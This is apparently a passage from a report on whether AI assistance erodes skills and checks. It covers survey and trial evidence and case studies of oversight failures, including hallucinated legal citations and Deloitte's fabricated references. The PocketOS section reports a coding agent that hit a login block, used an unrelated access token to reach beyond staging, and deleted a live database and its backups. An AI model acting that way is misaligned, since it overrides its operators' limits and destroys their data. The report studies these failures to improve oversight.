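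The report gives the question as "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which doesn't ask about the respondent's own skills. A doctor can be confident in her own judgement and still worry about her colleagues. Among patients, who have no clinical skills to lose, 68% were concerned too. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells UpToDate, a medical reference that the report mentions as a trusted place to check AI answers.

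A larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. According to mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%*, 70% of them worried about skill loss among medical students and residents. Their concern fits the experiments, which give more reason to worry about beginners than about experts, but it isn't independent evidence if the doctors had read about those experiments.

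*When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group poll of 70 senior executives. Half said they were observing deskilling in their organisations. Only one in ten companies had a company-wide strategy or had started targeted work on deskilling, and a third had not explicitly discussed it. The sample is small, and the consultancy sells advice to such companies. Even if the executives were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share observing deskilling would run from about 38% to 62%.

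The article warns that senior employees can keep up the appearance of high performance while their judgement gets worse. An executive who mostly sees finished work would miss that, which is a reason to doubt the executives' observations. Their reports about habits are probably more reliable. Almost 90% cited people relying on AI output without challenging it, which a manager can notice by asking a few questions in a meeting.

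### Programmers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared programmers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with recorded times. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

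The programmers could say how long a task had taken. They reported the times themselves, and the researchers had screen recordings of many tasks as a check. The programmers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. They went wrong in comparing the time a task took with the time it would have taken the other way. A pharmacist who wonders whether AI has made her a worse checker has to make the same kind of comparison. She can count the drafts she corrected today, but not the errors she missed or would have caught five years ago.

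The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found is probably out of date. METR, where they did their work, started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Either result could be due to chance, but the true gains were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason.

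METR (2026) had an AI model read records of seven employees' work and estimate how long it would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight hours. Neither estimate compares timed work with and without AI.

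AI therefore probably does speed programmers up now, but they may still misjudge by how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median respondent also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial were working more slowly with AI. Both findings could be right, because the trial studied different people and measured speed rather than value. But METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

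METR's own staff claimed the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, knowing about the trial changed their answers without changing their work. The hospital's pharmacists might likewise report more worry after a news story about deskilling, even if their skills had not changed, and less worry in a year with little such news, even if their catch rate was falling. If their answers follow the news rather than the errors they miss, the hospital can't use them to detect a decline in skill.

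### Confidence in checking AI answers

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, and 77% said they verify AI output. Neither figure measures how often clinicians catch errors. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists failed to correct most of the wrong suggestions, which is a reason not to rely on clinicians' own assessments.

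*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) compares people's confidence with their results. The researchers surveyed students and staff at one German campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants worked on four mathematics problems, and those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought the solution was right and whether they could prove it. Accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest, where about 82% thought the solution was right and about 69% thought they could prove it.

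The gap of about 35 points between confidence and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Only people who had used ChatGPT answered the confidence questions, while the accuracy figure comes from all submitted answers, so the two numbers may come from different people. In a group of 23, one person shifts a percentage by more than 4 points. The participants were volunteers and changed from one round to the next, so a change over time may only reflect who took part. The study had no comparison group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone could find the mistake in a wrong solution, which is the skill the hospital needs.

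### Questions worth asking

Surveys are still the best way to find out some things that no audit can show, such as which errors patients dread most or whether they would wait another hour for a second check. The answers would help the hospital decide how large a loss to assign to each kind of error, especially if the survey made patients choose between realistic options, as the eye patients had to.

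Pharmacists can also report their habits, such as how often they sign a sheet without opening the patient's record, or when they last wrote a sheet by hand. They may not admit to everything, but they know the answers. Habits can change fast. In Wolters Kluwer's surveys, the share of doctors who used AI at work several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. If the hospital saw a similar rise among its pharmacists, it should test their skills sooner, however confident they felt.

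The hospital could also combine a survey with a test by asking the pharmacists, after a round of planted errors but before giving the results, what share they think they caught. If they guess 90% and the true figure is 60%, the hospital learns both their catch rate and how far to trust their confidence. According to Goel and colleagues, some companies already put false AI answers into training exercises to see how staff respond, so those companies would only need to add the question.

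## Failures that exposed a weakness nobody had noticed

An organisation that never tests its checks may learn that they are weak only when something goes badly wrong. Investigators and judges then reconstruct what happened, and their records can show how an error got past each person who might have stopped it. Some of the best-documented cases predate modern AI, but the people in them also depended on a machine that was usually right.

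### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders 23 months later. The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency.

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, with two copilots in the cockpit and the captain resting. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. When the airspeed readings no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected and the copilots had to fly by hand.

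| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display is right again, and the aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the copilot flying applies full power and keeps pulling up |
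| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Pilots learn this in their first few hours of training. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. When the investigators simulated the first minute without the copilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to one side but stayed close to its original altitude.

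Air France, Airbus and the regulators had relied on crews to recognise a loss of airspeed readings and follow a procedure, but neither copilot called for it. The procedure includes switching off the remaining automatic guidance and setting a known pitch and engine power.

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, and found no sign that any of those crews had applied the procedure either. Four crews had not recognised the problem. But all 13 aircraft had stayed under control, and because a procedure existed, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities thought it dealt with the risk. They concentrated on the tubes. In April 2009 Air France decided to replace them on all its A330s and A340s. The first new ones arrived six days before the crash, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old type.

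The weakness was visible in flight data more than five years earlier. In November 2003, both pilots of an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM pulled the nose up when ice blocked at least two of the tubes and the autopilot disengaged. They set off the stall warning several times but recovered.

The BEA's findings on Air France 447 give more support to the view that the copilots had never acquired the skill they needed than to the common view that they had lost it to automation. They had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in using the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings there. Each had practised the procedure once in an A330 simulator during the previous six months, but in a climb just after take-off and with no alarms. On the real flight, one alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds of the emergency. Their stall exercises had been at low altitude, and they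 had been expecting the warning.

Some evidence also points to decline. An internal Air France review found that long-haul pilots sometimes flew poorly and noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. But the BEA had no earlier measurement of how well these two copilots flew by hand at altitude, so the crash can't show that either had got worse. The crash does fit Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people to take over in situations they have rarely practised.

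The BEA also named causes that had little to do with skill. The crew got no message that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. The bars that guide the pilot's steering kept disappearing and reappearing, and sometimes indicated that the nose should go up. The captain had gone to rest without clearly saying who was in charge.

The stall warning became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that trigger the warning, and it stopped. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped. More practice might have kept the crew out of the stall, but once they were in it, the warning could have confused a well-trained pilot.

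A lower French court cleared Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Atlantic crash in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter in May 2026 (Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The appeals court called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*). Airbus (2026) said it would appeal.

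### Court cases that never happened

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim by citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking ChatGPT for the copies could not expose the mistake, because ChatGPT had invented the decisions. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had persisted after the court raised the issue.

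These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started it in 2025. It held 206 cases that July (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

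The quarterly numbers have begun to fall from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models, but he may still find more rulings from recent months, so the fall could be smaller than it looks. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so no lawyer had signed those filings.

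One of the most serious cases of 2026 involved a prosecutor and a trial judge. Hannah Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years for murder and false imprisonment, had asked for a new trial. *Payne v. State*, a Georgia Supreme Court opinion (Land, 2026), describes how a prosecutor opposed the request with a brief that cited nonexistent cases, along with real ones that did not support its argument. The prosecutor then largely prepared the trial court's order denying the request. The judge adopted much of her draft, including the fabricated citations, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026).

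The errors came to light in March 2026, when Georgia Supreme Court justices raised them at a hearing on Payne's appeal. The justices had at first found nine bad citations, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*. The prosecutor admitted using AI and apologised for not verifying its citations. In May the court suspended her from practising before it for six months, threw out the order and sent the case back (Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026)). The court did not decide whether Payne should have a new trial. The false citations delayed that decision, and without the justices' check they would have remained in the ruling that kept her in prison.

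In April 2026, the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell made a similar mistake when it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court with inaccurate citations generated by AI. Its staff had not followed the firm's rules on using AI, and a separate review of citations missed the errors. The opposing firm found them, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised nine days after filing the motion.

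American lawyers who sign a court filing take responsibility for having made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Before AI, the signature was also fairly good evidence that the cited cases existed, because a lawyer who cited a case had usually found it in a library or database. Now a lawyer can produce a page of convincing citations without opening any of the cases, so the signature is weaker evidence that they exist. The court can still punish the lawyer who signed, but only after someone else has found the error.

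The threat of punishment may not be enough to make lawyers check their drafts, for the same reason that a pharmacist might sign a sheet without reading it. If a lawyer thinks that leaving a draft unchecked carries a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine, the expected fine is $50, which is equal to ten minutes' work at $300 an hour. Damage to the lawyer's reputation could cost far more.

Courts could have a program look up every citation and flag cases that don't exist. The program would have found some of the errors in Payne's case. But the prosecutor also cited real decisions for points that aren't in them, and somebody has to read the decisions to find those errors.

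### Deloitte's references

In December 2024, the Australian government gave Deloitte Australia a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who break the rules of their benefits. Deloitte's final report, delivered in July 2025, cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

DEWR, the department that commissioned the review, could rely on Deloitte's reputation and on the footnotes, which looked like evidence that somebody had consulted the sources. In correspondence that DEWR published, a journalist listed works that the report attributed to an academic, Lisa Burton Crawford. One reference was to a 2021 book and gave page numbers. Deloitte's reviewers or the department's staff could have searched for the book before the report came out.

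Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors. According to Accounting Times, he noticed more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues. The press reported the problem in August, less than two months after the date on the report. In October, Deloitte admitted that it had used AI, and the department published a corrected version without the nonexistent references (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and sent the department a written apology (Deloitte, 2025).

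The discovery depended partly on luck. Rudge recognised the errors because he knew the field and the people in it. If the AI had invented works by authors he had never heard of, he might have had no reason to look them up. The false references mean that readers can't trust the report's account of its sources, though they don't show that Deloitte's findings about the computer system were wrong.

### Horizon

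The longest-lasting failure of this kind involved accounting software, not AI. The British Post Office used a system called Horizon to keep the accounts of local branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when none was. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

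A criminal trial should have been a strong check because the prosecution has to prove its case, but a change in the law weakened it. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the prosecution to show that a computer was working properly before using its records as evidence. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the courts returned to an older presumption that machines work unless there is evidence that they don't. Green (2023), a lawyer and commentator, explains that this put the burden back on the defendant.

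A subpostmaster could in principle still produce evidence of a fault, but while she could see her own branch's figures, she had little access to the records that might have revealed a bug. Lord Arbuthnot, a peer who has campaigned on the scandal, says in *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (Parallel Parliament) that the repeal happened partly because the Post Office wanted easier prosecutions. He gives the example of Seema Misra, who went to prison when eight weeks pregnant.

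The presumption also helped hide the errors. A shortfall caused by a bug became evidence of theft, and the conviction could then seem to prove that Horizon was good at catching thieves. Convictions rose from about eight a year in the 11 years before 1999 (90 in total) to more than 50 a year from 1999 to 2015. Someone willing to doubt the software could have taken that rise as a warning, much as a hospital can learn from a jump in alerts.

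The presumption may not fully explain the convictions. Green thinks the prosecutions might well have gone differently under section 69. But according to Mayer Brown, most of the 90 earlier convictions came after Horizon came into use in 1996, while section 69 was still in force, so the old rule was not a complete safeguard. Horizon also spread to far more branches after 1999, which would have raised the number of false shortfalls under either rule.

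More than 500 subpostmasters exposed the faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, by suing the Post Office together. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. By then, the earliest of the roughly 900 convictions were about 20 years old. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the UK government accepts that the scandal showed a flaw in the legal presumption that computers work correctly. That presumption was still law in March 2026, when a peer called it an "absurdity" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

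A hospital could adopt the same presumption without any law. Suppose a patient's daughter calls to say the dose on his sheet seems wrong. The clerk looks it up in the drafting system, finds the same dose and tells her it is correct. The hospital has then lost one of its few chances to find an error the pharmacist missed.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, gave an AI agent a routine job. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was supposed to work only in a staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers can test changes safely.

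The agent ran into a login problem. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), it searched for a way around it and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The command erased the live customer database and the backups stored with it, and caused a 30-hour outage (Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*).

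Several safeguards could have prevented this. The agent had rules against acting on guesses but did not follow them. The staging environment should have kept the agent away from live data, but the token worked in both places. Railway's system did not require confirmation before deleting anything. The backups should have made the deletion reversible, but they were on the same storage volume as the database. Crane gave these details in a public post, which TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* summarises. He blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

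Crane's account is the main evidence, and he had reason to emphasise his supplier's mistakes over his own company's. Still, reviewing the agent's code before release would not have prevented the damage, because the agent caused it while working, before there was anything to review. The weak settings were there before the agent started, but as long as nobody sent a delete command to the wrong place, PocketOS seemed to have a protected database with backups.

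### What case reports leave out

These cases can't show how often such failures happen. Charlotin's database counts rulings about invented material, but nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so its 2,334 cases don't give an error rate. The count also leaves out every invented citation that no court noticed. In 2025 Charlotin suspected there were many more cases than he had found, but in November 2026 he said there were not that many, "all things considered". Both could be true, since the total could be far above 2,334 and still be a small share of all filings.

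Even organisations that require reports of problems don't hear about all of them. Air France's pilots filed nine reports of unreliable airspeed on its A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009. After the crash, the airline searched its flight data and found six more incidents that pilots had not reported through its reporting system, so the system had missed at least 40% of the incidents. Hospitals and law firms usually have no comparable recordings to search for unreported problems.

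People also investigate disasters far more thoroughly than near misses, so a collection of disasters contains few errors that were caught in time and can make checking look less effective than it is. In March 2026, Fortune reported an example from an executive at CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software. An AI assistant had written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have crashed the company's database. Someone caught it in time, so there was no outage to investigate.

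Hindsight also makes causes look more obvious than they were. Apparently none of the 13 earlier crews applied the airspeed procedure, and they all landed safely, so the Air France 447 copilots' failure to apply it does not by itself explain the crash. The 13 safe flights don't show that the risk was small, either. If each such event had a 20% chance of ending in a crash, there would be about a 5% chance of 13 in a row without one. The 2003 flight looks like an obvious warning only in hindsight. The BEA included it in its report because of what the recorders from the 2009 crash had revealed.

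### How checks fail together

Experiments usually test one check at a time, such as a radiologist's reading of a mammogram. Case reports show what happens when several people or systems are supposed to catch the same error. In Payne's case, the judge's review followed the prosecutor's but started from the prosecutor's draft. PocketOS kept backups in case it lost its database, but one command could erase both. Before Air France 447, having a procedure reassured the people who might otherwise have asked whether crews used it.

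Testing each check separately doesn't reveal this kind of dependence. Suppose a nurse at the hospital reads each medication sheet after the pharmacist does. Suppose also that in separate tests the pharmacist catches 80% of planted errors and the nurse catches 50%. If they work independently, the nurse catches half of what the pharmacist misses, so 10% of errors reach the patient. If the nurse only glances at sheets a pharmacist has signed, and catches one in ten of the errors the pharmacist missed, 18% reach the patient.

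To find out which is happening, the hospital has to plant errors in the AI's drafts and follow them through the whole process, stopping any that would reach a patient. With 200 planted errors, it would expect about 20 to get past both readers if the two checks were independent and 36 if the nurse was relying on the pharmacist's signature. The test should include the steps people assume are automatic, such as the program that blocks excessive doses. It should also include an outage the pharmacists don't expect, because the Air France crew had practised losing their airspeed readings only in an exercise they knew was coming.
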